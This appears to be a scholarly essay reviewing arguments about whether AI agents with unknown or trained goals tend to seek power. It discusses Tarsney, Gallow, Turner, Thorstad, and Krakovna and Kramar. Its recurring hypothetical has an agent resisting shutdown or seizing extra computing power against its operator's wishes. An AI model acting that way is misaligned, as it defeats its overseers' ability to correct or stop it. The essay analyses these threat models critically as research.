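A forecaster who expects an agent to seek information needs to know the exceptions to Good's theorem. The theorem covers only free information, which means that getting it must use no money, time or other resources and must not make the agent miss other opportunities. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists further conditions. One is that the agent's acts must not change the probabilities of the states that determine how well those acts turn out. The paper also cites Jack Hirshleifer's finding that information can reduce welfare because of how others respond when someone acquires it.

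Knowledge can also spoil what an agent wants. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reader who must choose between a crime novel and a biography, and prefers the novel for its suspense. If she first read a summary of the plot, she would choose the biography instead and enjoy herself less. She couldn't avoid this loss by ignoring the summary and choosing the novel anyway, because reading it would no longer give her the same experience.

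A more surprising exception comes from Gallow, who imagines a superintelligent agent named Sia that wants only paperclips. She first decides whether to hand over 90 paperclips, and then whether to hand over 1 more. Yesterday, predictors who are never wrong analyzed her program and gave her 100 paperclips if they foresaw that she would hand over the 1. If Sia keeps the 90, the predictors will tell her their prediction before she makes the second decision. If she hands over the 90, they won't tell her.

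Gallow's Sia chooses whichever act she would be most glad to learn she had chosen. While she is ignorant of the prediction, handing over 1 paperclip is good news, because it means she has received 100. Once she knows the prediction, she already knows whether she has the 100, so she will keep the 1. The predictors would have foreseen this and given her nothing. She can therefore expect to end up with 0 paperclips if she learns the prediction, and with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9 if she gives up 90 to remain ignorant. If she could bind herself to a plan, she would keep the 90, hand over the 1 despite knowing the prediction, and end up with 99.

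Tarsney's framework gives chance nodes fixed probabilities, so it doesn't cover Sia's case, in which the chance that she received the 100 paperclips depends on what she will do later. An artificial agent may have more reason than a person to consider what others can predict about its behavior, because people can copy and inspect software more easily than a human mind.

Even without a predictor, looking can mislead an agent whose observations are inexact. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with one hand that can point in any of 60 directions. You can tell where it points only to within one place on either side. You can bet that the position is odd or that it is even, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. If you don't look, each bet has an even chance of winning, so you buy neither. If you look when the hand is at 53, you learn only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these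 are even, so you give "even" a probability of 2/3, buy that bet and lose. The same thing happens wherever the hand points, so you do better not to look. Good's proof assumes that the things you might learn exclude one another, but here they overlap. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence works like this, but Ahmed and Salow's argument requires only that this view of evidence not be obviously false.

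Other exceptions concern agents that don't maximize expected utility. Many people would rather have $1 million for certain than an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No expected utility maximizer can have both preferences. Ahmed and Salow show that someone who has both should expect partial information about the draw to harm her in one of the two choices, because whatever she learned, she might then take the option she now rejects. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) examines agents that hold a range of probabilities and judge each option by its worst expected utility in that range. Free information can have negative value for these agents if they can't follow a policy that ignores it.

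The ability to ignore information therefore matters more than the information itself. Ahmed and Salow propose the safer principle that a rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to any question whenever it can freely do so. For example, you might program a computer to bet on heads if a coin is made of one metal and on tails if it is made of another, without ever learning which metal it is. You lose no options, because you could still program it to bet on heads in both cases. The new set of options includes the old one, even in the clock example. A forecaster can be fairly confident that an agent will want this kind of control, but should predict that it will seek information only where learning takes few resources and doesn't provoke a response from others.

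### Why some options can't be ranked

The four relations leave many pairs of options unranked. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can be even weakly convergent, so filling the gaps with a single measure of power would lose even weak convergence. One natural measure he considers takes, for every set of outcomes, the highest probability with which the agent could get some outcome in that set, and then averages these probabilities. This gives every position a number and so ranks any two, which means the proof applies to it.

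We can work through the proof with four outcomes and two options. Block lets the agent rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. Boost lets the agent raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, which leaves the other three with 1/6 each.

Consider first an agent that is content with every outcome but one, and has utility 1 for each of those three and 0 for the bad one. It would use Block to rule out the bad outcome, or use Boost on one of the good ones:

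EU(Block) = 1, EU(Boost) = 1 − 1/6 = 5/6.

Now consider an agent that wants only one outcome, with utility 1 for that and 0 for the rest. It would use Block to rule out one of the outcomes it doesn't want, or use Boost on its favorite:

EU(Block) = 1/3, EU(Boost) = 1/2.

The content agent prefers Block and the demanding one prefers Boost. Suppose that nearly all agents are of the content type, and that each outcome is equally likely to be the bad one. To satisfy regularity, we let a tiny fraction have utilities drawn from the whole range. This distribution meets all of Tarsney's conditions, and a random agent from it will almost certainly choose Block. But we could equally suppose that nearly all agents are of the demanding type, in which case a random agent will almost certainly choose Boost.

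A complete ranking must place Block above Boost, place Boost above Block, or tie them. Whichever it does, under some permitted distribution a random agent is more likely to choose the lower-ranked option or, if the two are tied, more likely to choose one than the other. The averaging measure happens to give both a score of 31/48, although almost every agent would choose Block under some distributions and Boost under others.

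When two options are unranked, ignorance of the agent's goals, as Tarsney defines it, isn't enough to say which is more likely, though one may still be more likely than the other. In this example, an agent prefers Block exactly when its two middling outcomes are worth more to it in total than its best and worst outcomes. To predict the choice, a forecaster would therefore need to know something about the shape of the agent's utilities, but not which outcome it favors. Tarsney expects the shape of an agent's utilities to matter in other cases too. An agent that finds most outcomes nearly as good as possible will want the power to avoid a few disasters, while an agent that finds most outcomes nearly as bad as possible will want the power to bring about the few that it likes. If an agent's utilities fall into two groups, near 0 and near 1, it will mainly want to end up somewhere in the upper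 group.

He concludes that if we derive a notion of power from first principles, without reference to how a class of agents gets its goals, either we can't use it to compare some positions or we can't use it to predict what agents will choose.

### Absolute power and a world of rivals

Forecasts become firmer when an agent has a good chance of getting almost complete control. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. An agent with this ability could produce any lottery over outcomes by choosing among them at random. It therefore has every lottery available from any other position, so no expected utility maximizer can prefer another position.

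Every agent finds absolute power at least as good as the alternatives, and most would prefer it to both Block and Boost. The demanding agent would value it at 1, compared with 1/2 for Boost. But the content agent can already get a utility of 1 from Block, so it has nothing to gain. In general, an agent that can already guarantee an outcome it likes best will not give up anything for absolute power.

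The argument doesn't require complete control of this kind, which is probably impossible. A small change in the available lotteries makes only a small change in their expected utility. Suppose an agent could give any one outcome a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three a probability of 0.01. The demanding agent would value this position at 0.97 and the content agent at 0.99. Near-absolute power is therefore nearly as attractive as absolute power. Tarsney thinks it will tempt most expected utility maximizers unless their prospects without it are already very good or the drawbacks of seeking it are very large.

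He contrasts this with a future in which many agents limit one another, as people do now. Even the most powerful person today can't hope for anything like absolute power, and seeking power usually means taking great risks and giving up other things, such as a quiet private life. The options then resemble Block and Boost more than absolute power, since each makes some things possible and rules out others. In such a world, a forecaster may learn relatively little from convergence about what agents will do.

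One agent's power needn't reduce another's. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them proposed. Each has absolute power over the pizza. But if they wanted different toppings and refused to defer, one could be sure of getting her way only if the others couldn't stop her. An agent that seeks power among others who disagree with it will therefore also seek to disempower them to some extent. Tarsney leaves open exactly when this happens.

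### Ranking Stop, Continue and Expand

The agent from earlier must let its operator switch it off (Stop), keep running within its limits (Continue), or try to take more computing power (Expand). Suppose four final outcomes are possible and each has a probability of 1/4 without the agent, which is the lottery it gets from Stop. If it chooses Continue, it can do nothing and get the same lottery, or it can work to prevent any one outcome, which leaves each of the others with a probability of 1/3. If it chooses Expand, it has a 1/3 chance of success, which would let it choose the outcome. If it fails, the operator switches it off and each outcome again has a probability of 1/4.

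An agent that chooses Expand can therefore give its favorite outcome a probability of 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. Expand offers the same lotteries as Boost, and Continue offers the same lotteries as Block. Stop ranks below Continue by interiority, so no agent with non-uniform goals would choose it. Neither Continue nor Expand ranks above the other. The content agent would choose Continue, and the demanding agent would choose Expand. If the chance of success rose to 9/10, the demanding agent would value Expand at 0.925. The content agent would value it at 0.975 but still prefer Continue, which it values at 1.

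The ranking of Continue above Stop depends on the agent caring only about the four outcomes. It might also care whether it is running, and Gallow argues that real agents can always have desires about which option they take. If we count "outcome A with the machine off" and "outcome A with the machine on" as different outcomes, the agent can't get from Continue what it would get from Stop. But if we relabel each "off" outcome as the matching "on" outcome, the lottery from Stop becomes one that Continue offers. Continue therefore still has more power by permuted inclusion, and a random agent choosing only between the two is at least as likely to continue as to stop.

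The agent might also object to breaking the operator's rule, regardless of the consequences. Tarsney thinks that if we allow preferences like this, we can't call any goal absolutely convergent, because an agent might have an arbitrarily strong aversion to a particular act. He suspects that weak and strict convergence would still hold, since someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals has no reason to think the agent is more likely to dislike power for its own sake than to like it.

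A forecaster who gives Stop a probability of 0.1, Continue 0.4 and Expand 0.5 therefore has good reason to rank Stop last. The 0.1 could cover the chance that the agent wants to be off or doesn't maximize expected utility. But the framework doesn't justify ranking Expand above Continue. For that, the forecaster would need a reason to think that demanding agents are more common than content ones, or that the bid for computing power is very likely to succeed.

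## Assigning probabilities to unknown goals

When neither of two options is better for nearly every goal, a forecaster can still ask which is better for more goals. Counting the goals won't work. Gallow proves that if two acts differ at all in their expected consequences, infinitely many possible sets of desires favor each act. As he notes, this doesn't refute the instrumental convergence thesis, which concerns what agents are likely to do. But it means that a forecaster needs a way to weigh one infinite collection of goals against another. Researchers have tried comparing each goal with rearranged versions of itself and drawing goals from a probability distribution.

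### Counting rearranged goals

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates rearrangement with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. An agent that gives death a utility of 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0 will go left and die. But these three numbers can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. Two of them put the 10 on death, and the other four put it on a piece of fruit. The same is true of any three different numbers, so twice as many of the six possible goals favor staying alive as favor dying.

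*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into theorems about Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent in reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards. The model has a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action, which sets the probability of each possible next state. A reward function represents the agent's final goal by giving each state a reward, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state. The agent may discount the future, counting a reward t steps away at γ^t of its full value, where γ is between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy collects a greater discounted total.

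Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" precisely using permutations. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and its permutations are all the ways of swapping those numbers among the states. Of two actions, one is optimal for most reward functions if, whichever reward function we start from, it is the better action under at least as many permutations as the other. This definition doesn't require a probability distribution over goals, but it counts every permutation equally. They concede in a footnote that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice.

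In the main example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for good. Each room has an upper and a lower state. The agent can stay in any of these states indefinitely except the left room's upper state, which it must leave at the next step. Swapping the rooms' labels turns everything the agent could do on the left into something it could do on the right. So whenever a reward function favors going left, the swapped version favors going right.

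The reverse isn't always true. An agent that gets a reward of 1 in either upper state and 0 everywhere else prefers the right-hand room, where it can collect the reward at every step instead of every other step. Swapping the rooms leaves this reward function unchanged, so it adds to the count of reward functions that favor the right without a counterpart that favors the left.

The general theorem has the same structure. Suppose that, after some relabeling of states, everything the agent could do following one action is part of what it could do following another, and that the agent can reach the states in question only through these two actions. Then the action that leaves more options open is optimal for most reward functions, at any discount rate.

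Other theorems in the paper cover agents that care only about their long-run average reward. Such an agent tends not to stay forever in any particular state if it could settle in others instead. It may still pass through that state, as a robot may cross the center of a room without staying there. But an agent can't leave shutdown once it enters. So if shutdown is a single state and the agent could settle in many others, most reward functions give it a reason to avoid shutdown altogether.

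Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as roughly the average, over many reward functions, of the best reward per step that the agent could get from then on. If we draw each state's reward independently and evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can move to either of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

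The option that gives an agent more power in this sense isn't always the best choice for most goals. The paper includes an environment in which seeking power is suboptimal for most reward functions. This can happen because a few goals that gain a great deal from an option can raise the average even if most goals lose a little.

The theorems apply to optimal agents in finite environments that they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad points out that this adds a lot to the theorems, because an agent gains power as the paper defines it whenever it puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, even if its goal is to save the whales.

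### Drawing goals at random

Gallow uses probabilities instead of votes. He represents an agent's desires by a number for each world, meaning a way that everything might turn out, and treats these numbers as random. He makes three assumptions about them:

- Equal means: we expect the agent to value every world to the same degree, μ.
- Symmetry: the value of a world is as likely to exceed μ by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount.
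- Independence: learning how much the agent values some worlds tells us nothing about how much it values the rest.

From these assumptions he proves that, in a one-off decision between any two acts A and B, the agent is exactly as likely to prefer A to B as B to A. The difference between their expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent, symmetric quantities in which the μ's cancel, so it is as likely to be positive as negative. This holds even if A would give the agent a fleet of data centers and B would destroy the agent, as long as we ignore the agent's later choices.

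With three or more acts, one act can be more likely than the others to be best, even though each act in any pair is equally likely to be the better one. Suppose A is certain to bring about one world, while B and C each give equal chances to four worlds of their own. The expected utilities of B and C are each an average of four values, in which high and low values partly cancel out, so they usually lie close to μ. The expected utility of A varies more widely, so A is more likely than B or C to be the best of the three, and also more likely to be the worst.

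Gallow measures this spread for the case in which the agent's values follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The standard deviation of an act's expected utility is then proportional to

√(sum of the squared probabilities of the worlds it might bring about).

For A this is 1, and for B and C it is √(4 × 1/16) = 1/2. If no world can result from more than one of the acts, A has about a 40% chance of being best, and B and C have about 30% each. In Gallow's own example, the three acts all have different spreads, and their chances of being best are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

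He also proves that if there are n acts and each leads to different worlds, every act has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of being chosen. This is because an act has an even chance of beating any one rival, and having beaten one rival can't make it less likely to beat the next. With three acts the minimum is 1/4, and with four it is 1/8. If Stop, Continue and Expand were simple one-off acts of this kind, a forecaster could not give Stop a probability of only 0.1, or give any of the three a probability above 1/2.

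Gallow does find three biases in what such an agent will choose. One is that it is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, as the example with A, B and C illustrates. He doubts that this bias supports Bostrom's list of convergent goals. An agent may be unable to foresee what it will choose after enhancing its own intelligence, so enhancement could leave more to chance. A disruptive agent's survival might also make the future less predictable than its destruction would.

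Gallow finds a second bias toward keeping one's present desires. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and then choose between prizes a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. There are three possible results: it keeps its desires and gets a, keeps them and gets b, or changes them and gets a. If we draw the values of these results independently from the same distribution, then in 2/3 of cases the best one involves keeping the desires. Gallow expects this bias to carry over to many other decisions, but not all. For example, an agent that only wants to press a certain button will press it even if doing so changes what it wants.

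The third bias is toward choices that leave more choices for later. Suppose that each day an agent can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. With five prizes and independent values, the first day's prize is the best in 1/5 of cases, so the agent waits with a probability of 4/5. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should choose a complete plan at the start and stick to it or predict its later choices and reason backward from them, but Gallow finds the bias in both cases.

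These biases don't make any particular act likely. Gallow compares the situation to asking someone to pick a number between one and a billion. The person is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, because people like round numbers, but is very unlikely to pick either. He concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

### Why Gallow and Tarsney reach different verdicts

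Gallow finds little support for power-seeking, while Tarsney proves that agents with unknown goals tend to choose power. The results are compatible because the two papers describe the agent's choice differently.

Tarsney allows different acts to lead to the same outcome, so in his framework an agent that survives can still reach every outcome that its destruction could lead to. Gallow includes the act in the description of the world, so destruction leads to worlds that survival cannot, and an agent might value one of those most. Gallow thinks this is more realistic, because an agent that loves calculating the digits of pi might not want to interrupt its work to take over the planet, even if it could calculate faster afterward.

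The number of later choices matters too. Gallow's finding that an agent is equally likely to prefer either of two acts applies to one-off decisions, even if the acts can lead to the same worlds. But the positions Tarsney compares usually contain further choices, so an agent judges each by the best thing it could do there. When Gallow considers sequences of choices, he also finds a tendency to keep options open.

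Gallow assumes more than Tarsney about how goals are distributed, so he can give exact odds for the earlier choice between Block, which rules out one of four outcomes, and Boost, which makes one of them more likely. Tarsney can't say which option an agent is more likely to prefer, because he allows nearly all agents to be content with most outcomes, or nearly all to be demanding. Gallow's assumptions exclude both populations. An agent prefers Block when its two middling outcomes are worth more in total than its best and worst. Reflecting all its utilities around their mean turns the best outcome into the worst and reverses the preference. Under Gallow's assumptions the reflected agent is just as likely as the original, so the probability that an agent prefers Block is 1/2, and the same is true of Boost.

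We now assign probabilities to Stop, Continue and Expand, using the earlier version in which an attempt to expand has a 1/3 chance of success. The values are independent and normally distributed, and we change only the description of the choice.

| Description of the choice | Stop | Continue | Expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off acts that leave equally much to chance | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Later choices, with outcomes shared between acts | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
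| Later choices, with outcomes that include the act | about 1/6 | about 5/12 | about 5/12 |

Stop ranks last in both versions with later choices, as the forecaster predicted. Expand never ranks above Continue, so the forecaster's higher probability for Expand needs other support.

### How many outcomes there are

To get these probabilities, we have to decide what counts as a separate outcome. Suppose being off is a single outcome and an agent that keeps running can choose among three others. If we draw each outcome's value independently from the same distribution, all four are equally likely to be the best, so continuing to run is best for 3/4 of goals.

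Now suppose the operator lets the agent choose which of ten pictures stays on its screen after shutdown. Shutting down then offers ten outcomes, all harmless, while continuing still offers three. By the same calculation, continuing is best for only 3/13 of goals, or about 23%. Adding the choice of pictures therefore changes the forecast from the agent probably resisting shutdown to probably accepting it.

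Thorstad uses a case like this against Turner and colleagues. He replaces their single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step, but it can never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabeled copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem then implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions.

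Thorstad argues that this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive responses. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then we could easily remedy the danger they describe by building a Dreamland for our agents. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but he notes that it abandons the style of counting that made it seem that few agents would choose shutdown.

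Tarsney's framework has the same difficulty, which comes from treating all outcomes symmetrically. The three outcomes of continuing can be relabeled as three of the ten pictures, so shutting down gives the agent more power by permuted inclusion. If an agent values the ten pictures almost identically, the pictures behave like a single outcome, and the share of goals that favor continuing returns to about 3/4. A defender can reasonably say that few goals would distinguish between the pictures, while many would distinguish between the things a running machine might do. But this is a claim about which goals agents are likely to have, so the forecast would no longer be based on ignorance alone.

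According to the principle of indifference, we should give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no reason to favor any of them. Philosophers have long known that the resulting probabilities depend on how we list the possibilities. If we know only that a ball has one color, we could give red a probability of 1/2 by listing red and not red, or 1/10 by listing red and nine other colors.

The same difficulty arises with continuous quantities. In a textbook example, a factory makes cubes with edges of up to 2 centimeters, and we know nothing else about them. What is the probability that a cube's edge is at most 1 centimeter? If we spread our probability evenly over the edge length, the answer is 1/2. If we spread it evenly over the area of a face, which could be up to 4 square centimeters, the answer is 1/4. If we spread it evenly over the volume, which could be up to 8 cubic centimeters,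 the answer is 1/8.

Utilities raise the same question. We could assume a uniform probability distribution over each outcome's utility, from 0 to 1, or over the cube root of that utility. Under the first assumption, Block and Boost are equally likely. Under the second, each outcome has a 50% chance of a utility below 1/8, and Boost is more likely than Block. Tarsney avoids choosing between such distributions by accepting only the conclusions that hold for all the distributions he permits.

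### What permutations tell us about a given agent

Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. This objection would apply even if we agreed on the list of outcomes. Suppose an agent in Turner and colleagues' example gives shutdown a value of 3 and no other state more than 2. It will shut down. Swapping the 3 with the value of a state in one of the rooms gives us an agent that would avoid shutdown, but it doesn't change what the original agent will do.

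He thinks the most natural interpretation of the theorems is that an agent which accepts shutdown was lucky to get such unusual values, and that slightly different training could easily have given it one of the many permutations of those values that favor staying on. To test this, he imagines choosing whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping these numbers describes someone who would rob her, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have become that person. If we added blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, most permutations would favor a crime, but the longer list would hardly make him more likely to commit one.

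Turner and Tadepalli apply the instrumental convergence argument to procedures that produce decisions instead of to individual agents. They call a procedure retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of results, A, to another, B. The procedure needn't produce optimal agents. If each setting that favors A corresponds to n different settings that favor B, with no overlaps, then among the permutations of any setting, at least n times as many favor B as favor A.

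For example, in the video game Montezuma's Revenge the player has five possible first moves, one of which is "down". A procedure that picks the move with the highest reward will choose one of the other four under at least four times as many permutations as it will choose "down". A procedure that chooses "down" whatever its settings isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they become more useful, because developers can direct a useful method at many tasks.

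This clarifies what is being permuted, but a count of settings still isn't a probability, because developers don't choose settings at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and they recommend expecting an arbitrary reward function to favor power-seeking only when we have no prior information. Thorstad is certain he wouldn't rob the old lady because he has such information about his upbringing and his other values. His objection therefore seems decisive against using the share of permutations as the probability that a well-studied agent will resist shutdown. It is weaker when we know nothing about where the agent's goals came from.

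A defender might also say that the exact share hardly matters. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't help a forecaster decide whether the probability is 50% or 5%.

### Goals about whole histories

The counting argument is even weaker if agents can have goals about everything that happens, including each of their own actions, because any behavior is then optimal for some goal. Gallow proves a version of this for single decisions in which worlds include the act. For any act, a goal can assign a value of 1 to every world that contains it and 0 to every other world. That act then has an expected utility of 1, and every alternative has 0.

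The same construction works for a whole lifetime. A machine that does nothing but spin in place perfectly maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to the history in which it spins from beginning to end and 0 to every other history. If we allow such functions, saying that an agent maximizes expected utility rules out no behavior. We can still ask which behaviors are optimal for more goals, but the answers are less useful.

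For instance, suppose an agent can shut down, build computers or spin in place at the first of ten steps. If it doesn't shut down then, it must either build or spin at each of the remaining nine steps. Shutting down leads to one history, while building first and spinning first each lead to 2^9 = 512. If we draw the value of each history independently from the same distribution, shutting down is best for only 1 in 1,025 goals, and building and spinning are equally likely to be the best first action. Counting goals this way therefore gives us a strong reason to expect the agent to survive, but no reason to expect it to acquire resources.

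Turner and colleagues exclude such goals by attaching rewards to states, so an agent can't value a sequence of moves for its own sake. Another common reply keeps these goals but gives more weight to simple ones. For example, we could give each goal a weight proportional to 2^(−k), where k is the length in bits of its shortest description. A goal that rewards exactly one arbitrary sequence of 1,000 two-way choices takes more than 1,000 bits to describe, so its weight is tiny. There are 2^1000 such goals, but they all share the instruction "reward exactly the following sequence", so together they have only about as much weight as one goal whose description is as long as that instruction. Goals such as making as many paperclips as possible then get a far larger share of the total weight than they would if every goal counted equally.

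This is a sensible answer to the spinning machine, although "spin forever" and "switch yourself off" are also fairly simple goals. The length of a description also depends on the language we use, and changing the language can considerably change the relative weights of short goals. The reply also creates a problem for anyone who relies on permutations. "The more paperclips, the better" is a simple goal, but if we shuffle its values randomly among the possible states of the world, we need an enormous table to list which state gets which value. The original and its permutations no longer have equal weight, so the vote that Turner and colleagues describe can't give us the probability.

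A forecaster who weights goals by simplicity must instead ask which simple goals favor each option, much as Bostrom did informally. The forecaster also needs a reason to think that real agents have simple goals, and that reason depends on how agents acquire their goals.

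## Using what is known about training

Developers choose what an AI system learns from and which behavior to reward, and they try to correct it when it misbehaves in testing, so its goals are not a random draw from all the goals we could write down. A forecaster who knows some of this history can discard the goals that don't fit it and ask what the remaining ones have in common. Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for optimal agents and left the extension to learned behavior for future work.

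### Goals that agree in training

Suppose a company trains a machine to sort parcels at a depot. In training, the machine gets a reward for each parcel it puts in the right bin on time. It runs on a fixed set of computers and never has a chance to shut down or use other machines. By the end, it sorts almost perfectly.

This record rules out some goals. A machine that only wanted to empty the depot would have thrown parcels into any bin and lost reward. But many goals remain, and they lead to the same behavior only as long as sorting parcels well best serves each of them. One midnight, after the machine has sorted the day's parcels, the operator gives it the choice described earlier: accept shutdown (Stop), keep running within its limits (Continue), or try to take more computing power against the operator's wishes (Expand). In this example, Expand has a good chance of success, and the depot's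 work doesn't require it.

| Possible goal | Choice at midnight |
|---|---|
| Sort as many parcels as possible, forever | Expand |
| Get this depot's parcels out on time every day | Continue |
| Do whatever the operator wants | Stop or Continue |
| Sort today's parcels, then use no more electricity | Stop |

If we weight the four goals equally and split the obedient machine's choice evenly between Continue and Stop, the probabilities are 1/4 for Expand and 3/8 for each of the other two. Nothing in the machine's training justifies the equal weights, and a longer list of goals would change the result. A general argument needs a way to consider all the goals that fit the record.

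### Krakovna and Kramar's argument

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023), researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind, assume that an agent learns a goal during training. They represent this goal by a reward function, which may differ from the one the trainers used. They divide the states of the environment into those the agent visited in training and those it didn't. A goal belongs to the training-compatible goal set if, in every state the agent visited, the action it has learned to take is the best one for that goal.

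One example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end are both compatible with the agent's training. When experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar now place the agent in a state it has never seen, where it can shut down or do something else. Shutdown gives it a reward once and nothing afterward. If it avoids shutdown, it can reach other new states, including some that it can revisit indefinitely. Their proof compares shutdown with these recurrent states:

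1. Take any training-compatible goal for which shutdown is the best choice.
2. A recurrent state pays its reward many times. If the agent cares enough about the future, shutdown can be best only if its single reward is larger than the reward of any recurrent state.
3. Swap the shutdown reward with that of one recurrent state. The agent can now collect the larger reward again and again by avoiding shutdown, so it will.
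4. The agent visited neither state in training, so the new goal fits its record as well as the old one did.

For example, suppose that shutdown gives a reward of 8, each visit to a recurrent state gives 0.5, and the agent's visits to that state add up to 10 after discounting. The agent prefers shutdown, because 8 is more than the total of 5 from the recurrent state. After the swap, shutdown gives 0.5 and the recurrent state gives a total of 80.

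If there are n suitable recurrent states, each goal that favors shutdown has n different counterparts that favor avoiding it. So among any compatible goal and its permitted rearrangements, at least n/(n + 1) of those that aren't indifferent between the two favor avoiding shutdown. This fraction is 3/4 with three recurrent states and 99% with 99.

A recurrent state is suitable for the proof if the agent's visits to it are together worth more than one immediate visit. Suppose an agent first reaches a state on its 30th step and can then stay there. With a discount factor of 0.9, its visits are worth only about 0.47 of an immediate visit, so the swap may fail. With a factor of 0.99, they are worth about 75 immediate visits. An agent that cares more about the distant future therefore tends to have more suitable recurrent states.

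Krakovna and Kramar take the terms "probable" and "predictive" in their title from the researcher Rohin Shah. Incentives to seek power are probable if trained agents are likely to have them, and predictive if they let us foresee undesirable behavior in new situations. A description of an agent can have only one of these properties. The CoinRun agent probably has some goal that fits its training, but we can't predict from this where it will run when the coin moves. We could predict that if we assumed it wants to reach the end of the level, but its training gives us no reason to prefer this assumption to the one that it wants the coin. The theorem is meant to have both properties, because it predicts what most of the compatible goals would lead the agent to do.

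### What the theorem assumes

The result depends on several assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list and invite others to relax. One is that no reward is negative. If every reward were negative, the agent would lose reward at each step it kept running, and an agent that cared enough about the future would choose shutdown. The theorem therefore assumes that the agent never loses reward by continuing to run, which is a lot to know about an agent whose goals are supposed to be unknown.

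Another assumption is that the agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training. The fourth step also requires that the agent couldn't have reached the new states during training. Otherwise, an agent whose goal gave one of those states a huge reward might have gone there instead of behaving as it did.

The most doubtful assumption is that the agent is equally likely to have any goal in the compatible set. On this assumption, we can't infer what the agent values in new states from what it values in familiar ones. A machine that had returned a thousand borrowed tools would be no more likely than any other machine to value returning a tool to an unfamiliar owner. Real learning systems do carry patterns over from familiar cases to similar ones, which is what makes training them useful.

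The random draw also explains why the theorem and the list of four goals give different probabilities for the parcel machine. If the machine could settle into three recurrent states, the theorem would give Stop a probability of at most 1/4, ignoring ties, but the list gives Stop 3/8. The list contains goals that people find easy to describe, while the theorem covers every way of assigning rewards to unseen states, most of which nobody would think of.

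### Agents that don't choose optimally

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent always makes the best choice for the goal it has learned. The counting theorem they take from Turner and Tadepalli doesn't require this assumption, because it applies to any retargetable procedure, however badly it chooses.

One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples amounts to a six-position dial that controls Pac-Man. He dies in position 1 and survives in the other five. Most settings keep him alive, even though the dial doesn't represent anything he values and he isn't maximizing anything. The four-to-one result for the opening move in Montezuma's Revenge also holds for a simple learner that tries the moves, with some random exploration, and then settles on the one with the highest estimated reward. It holds even though such a learner may choose wrongly after few trials.

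How retargetable a training method is depends on what it can teach. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might stay in the first room because its trainers gave the key there a higher reward than a sword several rooms away. If the method can teach the agent to reach the sword, swapping the two rewards will produce an agent that leaves. But DQN, an older learning algorithm, explores too poorly to train an agent to leave the first room, so swapping the rewards won't help. Similarly, Turner and Tadepalli thought in 2022 that reinforcement learning agents were harmless because they couldn't learn action sequences complex enough to keep themselves running against their designers' wishes. Resistance to shutdown should therefore become more common as training methods improve, which a forecaster can check.

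Turner and Tadepalli find the result less worrying when changing a procedure's settings can redirect it only between immediate actions, not final outcomes. They also acknowledge that we might want an agent to prevent its own deactivation if it shares human interests.

### Turner's warning

Turner later warned readers against applying the theorems about optimal agents to trained systems. In May 2023, he added a note to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his informal explanation of those theorems. He still thought the post was beautiful and its narrow technical claims were correct, but he called it "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He said it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning.

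In the theorems, the reward function is the agent's goal. In practice, a reward is a signal that the training algorithm uses to adjust a neural network. When an action earns more reward than expected, the algorithm makes similar actions more likely in similar circumstances. The network may end up with habits that earned rewards without representing reward or trying to get it. So a theorem about the best policy for most reward functions doesn't show which policy training will produce. Turner and Tadepalli's paper includes this caution in a footnote, and Turner says in his note that the paper treats rewards more realistically.

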